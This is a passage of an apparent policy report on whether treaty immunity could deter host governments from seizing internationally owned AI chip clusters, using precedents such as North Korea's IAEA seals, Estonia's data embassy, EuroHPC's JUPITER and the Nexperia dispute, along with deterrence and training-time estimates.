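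The guideline on disputes between organisations and states recommends that they settle their disputes "in good faith and in a spirit of cooperation", by whatever means suit the case. Okowa's *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* (2024) explains that the drafters agreed that the duty to settle disputes peacefully requires the parties to try, but not to succeed. They chose "should" over "shall" partly because they were unsure that international law places any such general duty on organisations. A proposal recorded in the International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3660th meeting* (2024) encouraged wider use of arbitration and courts but would not have made either compulsory.

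The Commission went further on immunity from national courts. The special rapporteur, August Reinisch, had proposed a guideline on "jurisdictional" immunity. Fife (2026) reports in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* that the drafting committee removed that word so that the guideline would also cover enforcement against an organisation's property. The committee also wrote that immunity "is to be respected", after some members objected that "should" would make it sound optional. In return, organisations with immunity must give private claimants another suitable way to settle disputes.

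A stockpile's owner could cite this against a creditor who wanted to seize its goods. The guidelines help much less against the host's own government, since they create no new court or means of enforcement. The Commission may have had little practice to work from. In *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal on the Third Report on the Settlement*, Oyarzábal (2026), one of its members, described disputes between states and organisations as relatively rare.

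### Broken seals in North Korea

Legal remedies depend heavily on other governments, so the alarm view should be tested against how those governments respond to a clear warning. The international plants that American consultants proposed in 1946 were never built, but the IAEA has since put seals and cameras on nuclear material in many countries, and two governments have openly removed them. These cases are only partly comparable to the seizure of an international stockpile, because the material already belonged to the two states. They interfered with the agency's equipment and access but took no uranium or plutonium from the agency.

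North Korea had frozen its nuclear site at Yongbyon under a 1994 deal with the United States. IAEA seals and cameras covered the reactor and about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the countries supplying it with fuel oil under the deal stopped their shipments. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor and asked the agency to remove its equipment. On 21 December it began breaking the seals and disabling the cameras itself, and the IAEA announced this publicly the next day.

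Other governments had more than a week's notice and then learned of the breach within about a day. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to make nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February. The Council discussed the matter in April and took no action. China organised talks. The United States was occupied with the invasion of Iraq and had to consider the damage North Korean artillery could do to Seoul.

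North Korea meanwhile restarted the reactor and said it had extracted the plutonium from all the rods. American visitors found the storage pond empty in January 2004. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme five days later. The broken seals had given other countries almost four years' warning of the test, much longer than the year or so the consultants had hoped for.

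### Missing cameras in Iran

Iran cut back monitoring more gradually. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, the IAEA had installed extra cameras, including some in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from February 2021 Iran withheld the recordings. On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran disconnected two cameras that day, and the next day the agency announced that Iran was removing 27.

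Other governments again knew almost at once and again did little at first. The United States added to its own sanctions, and talks on reviving the agreement continued without success. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned that after three or four weeks the agency would be unable to reconstruct what it had missed. Iran could now make centrifuges without the agency knowing how many it had. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level used in bombs, grew from about 43 kilograms in May 2022 to about 441 kilograms in June 2025. Inspectors could still measure that growth without the cameras because they could visit the enrichment plants.

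On 12 June 2025, three years after the cameras were removed, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to the agency. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. It would be an overstatement to attribute the attacks to alarm over the cameras, since Israel was reacting to Iran's growing uranium stock and much else.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and the inspectors left. In September it agreed to a plan for resuming inspections, but abandoned it after the UN's earlier sanctions resumed later that month. In November the IAEA's board was still demanding an account of the enriched uranium, which inspectors had been unable to check since the attacks. A camera on a stockpile has the same weakness, because a government that removes it alerts everyone but also stops them from seeing what it does next.

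Iran had some grounds to argue that it had accepted the extra cameras voluntarily and could withdraw them from its own workshops. A host that took someone else's uranium could not make that argument. But the Security Council failed to act in 2003 because its members disagreed about how to respond to North Korea, not because they were unsure what it had done. A clearer breach would not have settled that disagreement.

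## Legal protection for computing hardware so far

Governments have already given legal immunity to some computers on foreign soil. A data embassy is a data centre in one country whose contents or premises have immunity for the benefit of another. The best-known example is Estonia's in Luxembourg, which was set up to protect government records. An agreement on AI chips would have to protect the machines themselves, which are less of a focus in most existing arrangements.

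### Estonia's machines in Luxembourg

Estonia runs much of its government online. After large cyberattacks in 2007, it wanted a safe place abroad for copies of its essential registries (World Economic Forum, *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty*, 2026). It signed an agreement with Luxembourg on 20 June 2017. Patrick Houtsch, the director of Luxembourg's government IT centre, said providing data centre services "along with immunity" was the innovative part (Euronews, 2019).

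The full text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), the bill that asked Luxembourg's parliament to approve it. Luxembourg provides a "dedicated data centre space", which Estonia leases. Estonia owns the machines and the software licences. The agreement protects the space, the machines and the data in different words:

- The premises are inviolable and "exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution".
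- The equipment has "immunity from every form of legal process".
- The data count as Estonia's archives, which are inviolable and have the same four exemptions as the premises.

The clause on equipment is narrower than the General Convention's clause on property, which also lists requisition and confiscation by a government. This matters little while the machines are in the room, because no Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval. But if a technician took a server away for repair, Estonia would have to argue that a minister's requisition order counts as "legal process". It could cite Luxembourg's explanation to parliament, which describes the equipment as exempt from seizure.

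Luxembourg may presume Estonia's approval to enter the premises in a fire or another emergency that could endanger safety and needs immediate protective measures. It must protect the premises as well as it protects its own, and provide them "in full working condition". The owner of a uranium store has little need for the second promise, because uranium can sit in a cylinder for decades without electricity. A host can stop a data centre, however, by cutting off its power or cooling water. Luxembourg would break the agreement by doing this, even if nobody entered the premises.

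Either country can end the arrangement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify one, Luxembourg must protect them as it does its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia collects them. The drafters were probably thinking of an invasion that left it unclear who governed Estonia. The clause might not help if the authorised representative signed an order under threat, as the directors of the Czechoslovak central bank did in 1939.

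Disputes go to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. If the tribunal is incomplete three months after a request for arbitration, either country can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint the missing arbitrators. At the IAEA's uranium bank, the same process could take a year.

Despite the nickname, the data centre is not legally an embassy. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the main treaty on embassies, doesn't apply to it. The agreement gives no immunity to people, so it would not protect a technician if the police ordered them to unlock a server rack.

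Luxembourg is not known to have interfered with Estonia's servers, and it has no evident use for the records on them. Both countries belong to the European Union and NATO. Estonia also has less to lose than the owner of a chip stockpile would. If it keeps the originals at home and encrypts the copies, a host that seized the servers would get ordinary hardware and data it couldn't read. AI chips can't be copied or encrypted, and whoever controls them can usually run other programs on them.

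### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia has proposed a much larger scheme in its draft Global AI Hub Law. Its communications regulator published the draft for comment from 14 April to 14 May 2025, according to CST (2025). The draft covers the hosting of foreign data and computing services and, despite its title, doesn't regulate AI. It describes three kinds of "hub", each of which can be a whole data centre or a separate part of one. *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, compares them.

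| Hub | Who operates it | Whose law applies | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's | Broad, with details left to a treaty |
| Extended | An outside operator | The foreign government's | Possible, but the wording is unclear |
| Virtual | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | That of the foreign state where the customer is based | None |

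Only the private hub closely resembles Estonia's arrangement. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes the draft as offering "appropriate immunities and privileges" for staff, premises, communications, data and "technology stack". "Technology stack" presumably includes chips, although engineers also use the term for software alone. Saudi Arabia and the foreign government would settle the details in a bilateral agreement, which could define the hardware more precisely.

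In a virtual hub, foreign law applies to the customer's content, and a foreign court could order the provider to produce or preserve it. This arrangement gives nobody a claim to the machines, which a local company operates. Saudi authorities could also act if they reasonably considered the hosting harmful to the kingdom or another state.

The Saudi draft law has broad exceptions. Saudi officials could enter a private hub to deal with a fire or a national emergency, according to *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025). The Council of Ministers could end any agreement if diplomatic relations with the other country ceased, or to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty. Under a general clause, nothing in the law may prejudice those interests. The clause resembles the security articles in CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France.

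A Saudi law can't by itself release Saudi Arabia from a treaty. If a bilateral treaty allowed termination only on two years' notice, Saudi Arabia would breach it by ending it overnight, even if Saudi law permitted this. A foreign government would therefore need to make sure that the treaty didn't repeat the law's exceptions.

Accounts of the draft differ on how long protection would last after termination. Pinsent Masons describes a period of 120 days, or longer if the termination notice allows it. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported that foreign governments would have 120 days to retrieve their data. But Al Tamimi (2025), a law firm in the region, gives 120 days as an example for virtual hubs and says the bilateral agreement sets the period for the other two kinds. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* also describes either an agreed period or one of up to 120 days,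 depending on the hub. The more detailed reading by Al Tamimi and Reed Smith is probably right, so a foreign government with a private hub would have to negotiate its own deadline.

It would also have to negotiate the right to take its machines out of the host country. Pinsent Masons describes the transition as time to move "data and services" to another host, and O'Connell describes an orderly wind-down or relocation of data operations. Neither mentions a right to export hardware, so a host could comply with a clause on data and still keep every machine. Moving chips also requires physical transport and customs clearance, and perhaps an American licence if the chips are American.

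As of early December 2026, Saudi Arabia is not known to have passed the law. The World Economic Forum still called it a draft in 2026, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not enacted. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (July 2026) does not include it in a list of recent Saudi AI policies, though this is weak evidence because the list concerns other measures.

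Data embassies might also let the United States control computing power in Saudi Arabia, EnterpriseAM reported, citing Bloomberg. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to send 18,000 advanced chips there, the first part of a plan for several hundred thousand, according to Computer Weekly. Some in Washington worried that the technology would reach China. A data embassy clause like Estonia's, however, protects only equipment that the foreign government owns, and the buyer was a Saudi company. The United States would have to own the chips or get a treaty that protected its control over the company's machines.

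### Moving data is easier than moving machines

A 2026 World Economic Forum paper, written with the consultancy Bain & Company, includes a framework for governments negotiating a data embassy. It distinguishes treaties such as Estonia's, which offer strong inviolability, from national laws that let foreign users keep their own legal protections. Bahrain has passed such a law, while Monaco made a treaty with Luxembourg in 2021. A national law is quicker to arrange, but the host's parliament can generally repeal it without anyone else's consent.

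One of the framework's principles is "exit portability", which means that users can move their data and workloads elsewhere. The World Economic Forum recommends written exit plans and regular drills in which operators practise the move. This helps a government that rents computing power, because it can run the same programs on another provider's chips. It helps the owner of a chip stockpile much less, because the host country would still have the chips after the programs moved abroad.

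The framework also recommends strong encryption, with no intermediary holding the keys. Data embassies are meant to keep outsiders from seeing what the computers are doing, but inspectors under an AI agreement would need to see it. If drafters copied the Estonian clauses on data into such an agreement, an operator could refuse to show inspectors its records by claiming they were inviolable. The agreement would have to stop the host from taking the machines while still letting inspectors check them.

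### What private owners can claim

Companies own most AI chips and usually have no immunity. If they own data centres abroad, an investment treaty may protect them. More than two thousand of these treaties are in force, mostly between two countries. A typical one forbids the host country to expropriate a foreign investment unless it acts for a public purpose, follows due process, doesn't discriminate and pays compensation. Most also let the investor take the host to international arbitration without the investor's government having to bring the case.

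Expropriation can be lawful if the government compensates the owner. Even when it is unlawful, tribunals usually award money. The investment rules between the United States and Mexico let a tribunal order the return of property, but the government may always pay instead. In 2015 arbitrators ordered Zimbabwe to return farms to a Swiss-German family or pay them a larger sum.

Awards of money are also easier to enforce than orders to return property. Many cases go to the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID. Under the convention that created it, courts in every member state must enforce the financial part of an award like a final judgment of their own, but they have no such duty to enforce an order to return property. The owner of a seized cluster could therefore ask courts abroad to make the host pay, but would have much more trouble getting them to order the machines back. If the host refused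 to pay, the owner would still have to find state property that isn't immune from execution.

Suppose a government seized 10,000 H100 chips from a foreign company. The whole cluster would have cost a little over $310 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. If the company won its case several years later, the government would pay something like the market value on the day of the seizure, plus interest, so the seizure would in effect have been a forced purchase.

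Investment treaties have two other gaps. Some include a security exception that lets the host take measures it considers necessary, and a government that wanted AI chips would very likely invoke it. The treaties also protect only foreign investors. If the United States took over an American company's data centre in Virginia, the company would have to rely on the US Constitution, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation.

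### Monitored clusters in the draft superintelligence treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, have drafted a treaty that would limit unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. Chips would count together if they were in the same place or had fast connections to one another, so nobody could evade the limit by spreading them across several rooms. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building.

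The draft's rules on training bind each government and "any entity within its jurisdiction", which suggests that companies could keep running clusters under supervision. They could train small models freely. A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ computing operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and anything larger would generally be prohibited. The inspectors would have a great deal of power over what the machines did but could not take storage devices or data away.

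If companies kept their chips, immunity for an international body's property would do little to protect the clusters. A government that nationalised chips from one of its own companies would not be taking property from the treaty's coalition. In this respect, the chips would be more like North Korea's fuel rods than the IAEA's own uranium in Kazakhstan. The change of owner alone might be legal, so other governments would have to look for a breach in what happened next, such as the expulsion of inspectors or a prohibited training run.

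Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. The coalition would respond to an open violation first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and countries could then disrupt the project by other means. But the treaty's executive council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could take active decisions only by consensus. If either country seized the clusters on its own soil, it could block a response from the council, and the other would have to act alone or with allies.

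Scher and colleagues also consider whether keeping the chips is too risky, because a country that abandoned the treaty might be able to build a superintelligence quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI systems, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

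### Who would own a shared AI project

Other proposals would bring computing power under common control. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making one international institution the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Several groups have called for a "CERN for AI", though the comparison with CERN evidently leaves open who would own the chips. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the comparison in 2025 when describing a plan to build large computing centres through partnerships between governments and companies.

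A new body that copied CERN closely would own its machines, but it might also have to accept security clauses like CERN's.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought suggest another precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat ran a global network of communications satellites. Under its interim arrangements of 1964, the members owned the satellites in undivided shares, so Comsat, the American member, owned about 61 percent of every satellite. When the permanent treaty took effect in 1973, Intelsat became the owner and the members held financial shares in it.

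For chips, the later arrangement would be safer because a single owner could rely on a single clause for protection. If twenty governments and companies each owned a fraction of every chip, some would have to rely on sovereign immunity and others on investment treaties, and a creditor of one company might try to claim its fraction.

Intelsat is not a test of how well such a clause works against a host, though, because its most valuable property was in orbit. The ground stations that customers used were on national territory, but national telephone companies or governments generally owned them, rather than Intelsat. A country could disconnect itself from the network but couldn't seize the satellites.

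The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking is a closer precedent. It is an EU body, whose members include the EU and more than thirty countries, that buys supercomputers and places them in national research centres. It owns JUPITER, which began full operation in 2025 at Jülich in Germany. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100, roughly 1,500 times the limit in the draft superintelligence treaty. A German research centre houses and operates it, much as a Kazakh company operates the IAEA's uranium store.

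EuroHPC's governing regulation gives it the EU's privileges and immunities. These make EU premises inviolable and exempt them from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation. They also bar administrative or legal "measures of constraint" against EU property unless the EU's Court of Justice authorises them. The protection for property is probably more useful for the JUPITER supercomputer, since lawyers could dispute whether a computer hall at a German research centre counts as EU premises. If Germany took the machine anyway, the European Commission could bring a case against Germany, and the Court could eventually impose fines.

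This protection is stronger than what most international bodies have, because German courts already apply EU law and Germany depends on the EU in many other ways. Germany also helped pay for JUPITER, and German researchers use it, so the government has little reason to seize it. A worldwide AI project could copy the immunity clause, but it would not have a court with comparable authority over the United States or China.

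| Arrangement | Owner of the machines | What has protection | Main exceptions | Exit terms | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's data embassy | Estonia | Premises, equipment and data | Fire and other emergencies | 24 months' notice; Estonia gets its equipment back | Binding arbitration |
| Saudi private hub (draft) | Presumably the foreign government | Premises, staff, communications, data and "technology stack" | Emergencies; national security | Left to the bilateral agreement | Left to the bilateral agreement |
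| Saudi virtual hub (draft) | Usually the service provider or its suppliers | Customers' data, through foreign law | Acts harmful to Saudi Arabia or another state | 120 days or longer to move data and services | Foreign courts, for disputes over data |
| EuroHPC supercomputers | EuroHPC, an EU body | Its premises and property | Measures that the EU's Court of Justice authorises | EuroHPC can later transfer a machine to the centre that houses it | EU's Court of Justice |
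| Foreign company's data centre | The company, if it doesn't lease them | The value of the investment | Expropriation with compensation; security, in some treaties | Protection often continues for 10 to 20 years after the treaty ends | Arbitration, usually for money |

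## Whether immunity could deter the seizure of AI chips

Luxembourg has little use for the Estonian records it stores, but almost any government could use 100,000 AI chips. Whether an immunity clause would deter a host from seizing them depends on what the host expects to gain and lose. Henkin and the Chayeses, the sceptics, and the planners of 1946 each emphasised a different part of that calculation.

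### When a host would seize the chips

A government that weighs the consequences will seize a cluster when it expects to gain more from using the chips than it would lose through other countries' response and the end of the arrangement:

*s* × *V* > *p* × *R* + *L*

- *V* is what using the chips is worth to the host.
- *s* is the chance that the seizure works, meaning that officials carry out the order and engineers get the chips running.
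- *p* is the chance that other governments respond in earnest.
- *R* is what their response would cost the host.
- *L* is what the host loses because the arrangement ends, such as fees, computing time and its good name as a host.

Immunity mainly affects *s* and *p*. If officials are as reluctant to break a treaty openly as Chayes and Chayes thought, an order to seize immune property may lead to delays, leaks and resignations, which lower *s*. A clear breach raises *p* because it leaves other governments less room for doubt. Governments that have committed themselves in advance are more likely to respond and can do so sooner. The host gains more the longer it runs the chips, so a response that stops the machines on the third day could wipe out most of *V*, while the same response a month later might only punish the host for something it has already finished.

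An immunity clause cannot change how badly a government wants computing power or how much its trading partners could hurt it. It also cannot make those partners want to retaliate, as UNRWA found in East Jerusalem.

The next table uses invented figures. The low-stakes host wants the chips for ordinary purposes, such as renting them to local companies. The high-stakes host believes a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI and values the chance to catch up at $100 billion.

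| | Low stakes, no immunity | Low stakes, immunity | High stakes, no immunity | High stakes, immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of using the chips (*V*) | $2bn | $2bn | $100bn | $100bn |
| Chance that the seizure works (*s*) | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of a response (*p*) | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Cost of the response (*R*) | $5bn | $5bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| Loss from ending the arrangement (*L*) | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
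| Expected gain | $1.8bn | $1.6bn | $90bn | $80bn |
| Expected loss | $1.5bn | $3.5bn | $10.5bn | $30.5bn |
| Does the host seize? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Immunity deters the low-stakes host, mostly because it triples the chance of a response. The high-stakes host would go ahead even if a response were certain, since it would lose $50.5 billion and still expect to gain $80 billion. The result for the low-stakes host depends heavily on the tripling, and nobody has measured how much an immunity clause changes the chance of a response.

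### Twelve days of computing, 307 days in court

The planners of 1946 thought that other countries would have a year or so to react after a host seized an atomic plant. A rough equivalent for chips is the time a host would need to train a powerful AI model:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × effective operations per second per chip)

If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence, has notes on a draft treaty much like the one by Scher and colleagues. According to the notes, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations if they used low-precision arithmetic and ran at half their maximum speed. Each chip would then perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The notes describe these assumptions as realistic but optimistic.

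At that speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform 10²⁰ operations per second. They would pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours and complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese model of 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which the same cluster could perform in about 11 hours. Today's strongest models probably took far more operations to train.

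| H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 198 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

Legal proceedings take much longer. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 October 2025* (2025), on 19 December 2024 the General Assembly requested an opinion on Israel's obligations. The Court delivered it 307 days later, enough time for the largest cluster in the table to finish 26 runs of 10²⁶ operations. The Court was answering a broad question about a war, and it can issue interim orders within weeks in a case between states. But even a few weeks might be too long, and the LEU Bank's procedure can take a year just to appoint the arbitrators.

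The 12-day estimate covers only arithmetic. The host also needs:

- **Power.** A cluster of this size draws more than 100 megawatts. The host government usually has authority over the grid, so power is more likely to be a problem for an owner who has fallen out with the host than for the host itself.
- **Staff.** Few engineers have run a training job on 100,000 chips, and foreign ones may leave.
- **Software and data.** The owner may have locked the machines or wiped them, and the host needs its own training program and a large body of text to train on.
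- **Spare parts.** Chips, cables and cooling equipment fail all the time in a large cluster, and the host would have to replace them from whatever was in the storeroom.
- **Models.** A host that captures a strong model along with the chips can skip the training and start running copies of it almost at once.

Twelve days is much too short for a government that had to assemble a team and a program after the seizure, where several months would be a better guess, and too long for one that captured a trained model.

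### Chips compared with uranium and gold

Chips combine some of the properties that make gold tempting with others that make uranium awkward to steal.

| | Low-enriched uranium | Gold | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate usefulness | Low: reactors need it as finished fuel, and bombs need much higher enrichment | High, if the host can find a buyer or lender | High, if staff, software and power are ready |
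| Loss of value with age | Very little | None | Fast, as newer chips come out |
| Portability | Heavy cylinders that need permits and special handling | Easy to move by truck or plane | Single chips are easy to move, but a whole cluster is not |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | High, if the host can't enrich uranium or make fuel | None | High for most countries, for parts, software and replacements |

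At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. Gold worth that much at $4,000 an ounce would weigh about 24 tonnes and fit on a few trucks, while the chips, installed in servers, would weigh well over a thousand tonnes. The weight makes little difference to a host that wants to use the chips where they are, but it would make it harder for the owner to evacuate a cluster before a crisis and for a host to hide the chips afterwards. Individual H100s are small enough to smuggle, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out, whereas the Cerebras WSE-3, a single chip about the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal.

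Ageing makes chips less attractive to a host that plans to keep them for ten years. But it also gives a host that does want them a reason to seize them early, and it reduces what the owner can hope to recover. Chips returned after five years would be obsolete, unlike the gold that Czechoslovakia finally got back in 1982.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

In 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to limit the control that Wingtech, a private Chinese firm, had over the chip company Nexperia. The case is a recent example of how a host uses its legal powers over technology that it considers vital, and how the owner's government responds. It differs from the seizure of an international stockpile because Nexperia was privately owned and had no treaty immunity. The company also makes simple chips for cars and household appliances, not AI chips, and the government mainly wanted to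 keep Nexperia's factories and know-how from leaving.

Nexperia, headquartered in Nijmegen, meets about 40 percent of the European car industry's need for such chips, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. The minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, told parliament in *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (2025) that his ministry received its first reports of trouble on 18 September 2025. Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was allegedly moving money and technology improperly to a company he controlled outside the group. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites.

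On 30 September, Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, an emergency supply law that no minister had used since 1952. The order let him block company decisions that could harm Nexperia's production, knowledge or continuity for up to a year, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Ordinary production could continue. Wingtech could go to court, but Baker McKenzie's *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia* (2025) notes that judicial review would not suspend the order.

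Some of Nexperia's directors then asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam appeal court that handles company disputes, to investigate. The chamber suspended Zhang on 2 October and soon afterwards put all but one of the company's shares under an independent administrator. The Dutch government says in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that it had no part in these decisions.

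China responded on 4 October, four days after the minister's order, by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), so European customers soon ran short. On 1 November the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume the exports, and on 19 November Karremans suspended the order, which had been in force for 50 days. Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) notes that he did not revoke it. China's export restrictions were probably a major reason for the suspension, although the American and Chinese negotiators were also bargaining over much else.

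Wingtech still did not get its company back, because the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and upheld Zhang's suspension (DutchNews.nl, *Court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). In June an advocate-general advised the Dutch Supreme Court that the Enterprise Chamber had acted on sound legal grounds (Drimble, *Advocaat-generaal*, 2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing the company, with fines of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials are now looking for investors but deny trying to expropriate Wingtech. The officials also say that Wingtech has in effect taken control of the Chinese subsidiaries. Each side therefore now controls much of what is on its own territory.

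The owner, Wingtech, has suffered heavy losses. Its revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026) reported in May that Wingtech intended to seek about $8 billion from the Dutch state in arbitration. Even a complete victory would come years after the order.

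An immunity clause like the General Convention's forbids interference by executive action, so it would have made the minister's order harder to defend. It would also have barred a court from taking control of property that an international body owned. But both the minister and the court acted on the company and its management. A stockpile's operator might be a local company with no immunity, and a host could gain control of the data centre by acting on that company in the same way, without issuing any order against the chips.

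The order also failed to alert the public quickly. The government told China, the United States, Britain and Germany about it almost at once, but published nothing until 12 October, after others had disclosed it. A host with worse intentions might tell nobody, so other governments would need inspectors or cameras inside the building where the chips are stored, or a duty on the operator to report any such order the same day.

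### Leverage and physical attack

A host can also benefit from a data centre by threatening its owner. Brookings considers this risk to the United States, after President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If much of the American AI industry came to depend on such sites, their hosts could use them to put pressure on Washington in a diplomatic dispute, and moving the work elsewhere would be expensive. This is Vernon's obsolescing bargain applied to computing. Brookings adds that local law may let even a friendly government compel a company to disclose data or change its operations.

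A host usually loses less by making threats than by seizing the chips. A threat may not breach any obligation, so other governments are less likely to respond, and the host keeps the arrangement and its fees. Immunity helps against threats only if the agreement also covers the means of pressure, such as electricity, cooling water, work permits and the customs clearance of spare parts. The Brookings paper, which is the start of a longer project, describes these risks but doesn't measure how often hosts would act this way.

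It also describes the danger of attack by the host's enemies, who aren't bound by the host's promise of inviolability. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, in response to an American military operation. The strikes interrupted the power supply and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further damage. Brookings concludes that an agreement with the host can't guarantee the machines' physical safety. An attack would also give the host a good reason or a pretext to enter under an emergency clause.

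The same fragility could help to deter a host from seizing the chips. Brookings points out that damage to cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that gathering chips at known sites would make them easier to destroy if a government kept violating the treaty, and that other countries could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage. Those countries could therefore physically stop a training run within days. But they would have to attack another country's territory, and few would risk that against a state with nuclear weapons.

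### The case that chips are easier to protect

Dependence on suppliers may deter a host better than any treaty, because a government that seizes a cluster may lose access to the next generation of chips. Suppose the invented low-stakes host would lose access for five years to new chips worth $300 million a year to it. Ignoring interest, that adds $1.5 billion to *L* and raises the host's expected loss without immunity from $1.5 billion to $3 billion, so it would leave the chips alone even without immunity.

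The argument works well for most countries, but less well for a government that makes its own chips or already expects an embargo. It also assumes that the host is thinking several years ahead. The extra $1.5 billion wouldn't matter to the high-stakes host in the example, because it thinks the next few months will decide its position.

The Nexperia case is mixed evidence on this point. Dutch and European dependence on the Dongguan plant gave China an effective way to retaliate, and the minister backed down within two months. But this dependence had not stopped the minister from issuing the order. Either the Dutch government did not expect China's reaction or it thought the risk worth taking.

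Supporters of immunity can also argue that a clear breach would speed up sanctions. The North Korean precedent is discouraging, because sanctions came almost four years after the country broke the seals. China responded to the Dutch order within four days, without waiting for a tribunal to find a breach. Governments seem to act quickly when their own interests are at stake and they have a suitable measure ready.

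Few governments lost anything themselves when Israel took UNRWA's buildings, but members of an AI agreement might well have more at stake. If they had signed a treaty because they feared superintelligence, a host that expelled the inspectors and started a prohibited training run would be threatening all of them. This is probably the best reason to expect a stronger response than the UN has had, and it makes a clear signal of a violation more valuable. This reason is weaker if the members no longer agree about the danger by then, or if some of them are tempted to seize the chips on their own soil.

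### Which clauses would deter most

Terms that limit what a host can do with the chips in the first weeks would probably add the most deterrence, because they could also deter a high-stakes host. The simplest such term is a cap on how many chips any one country holds. A host with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 116 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, during which other governments could try to stop it. If a tenth of the chips were worth a tenth as much to the high-stakes host, its expected gain in the invented example would fall from $80 billion to $8 billion, below the expected loss of $30.5 billion. Other governments might respond less strongly to a smaller seizure, but even a $15 billion response would be enough.

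The cap has two large weaknesses. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and China, which would be very unlikely to send them abroad. And 10,000 chips can still exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in a little over a day.

The equipment could also slow down a host that seized it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024) describes limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which is enough to run a language model but not to take part efficiently in a larger training run. The proposal is meant to help inspectors, but it would also force a host to rewire the cluster before training a large model. The consultants of 1946 wanted a similar effect from denatured uranium. A host with enough time and skill can undo either measure.

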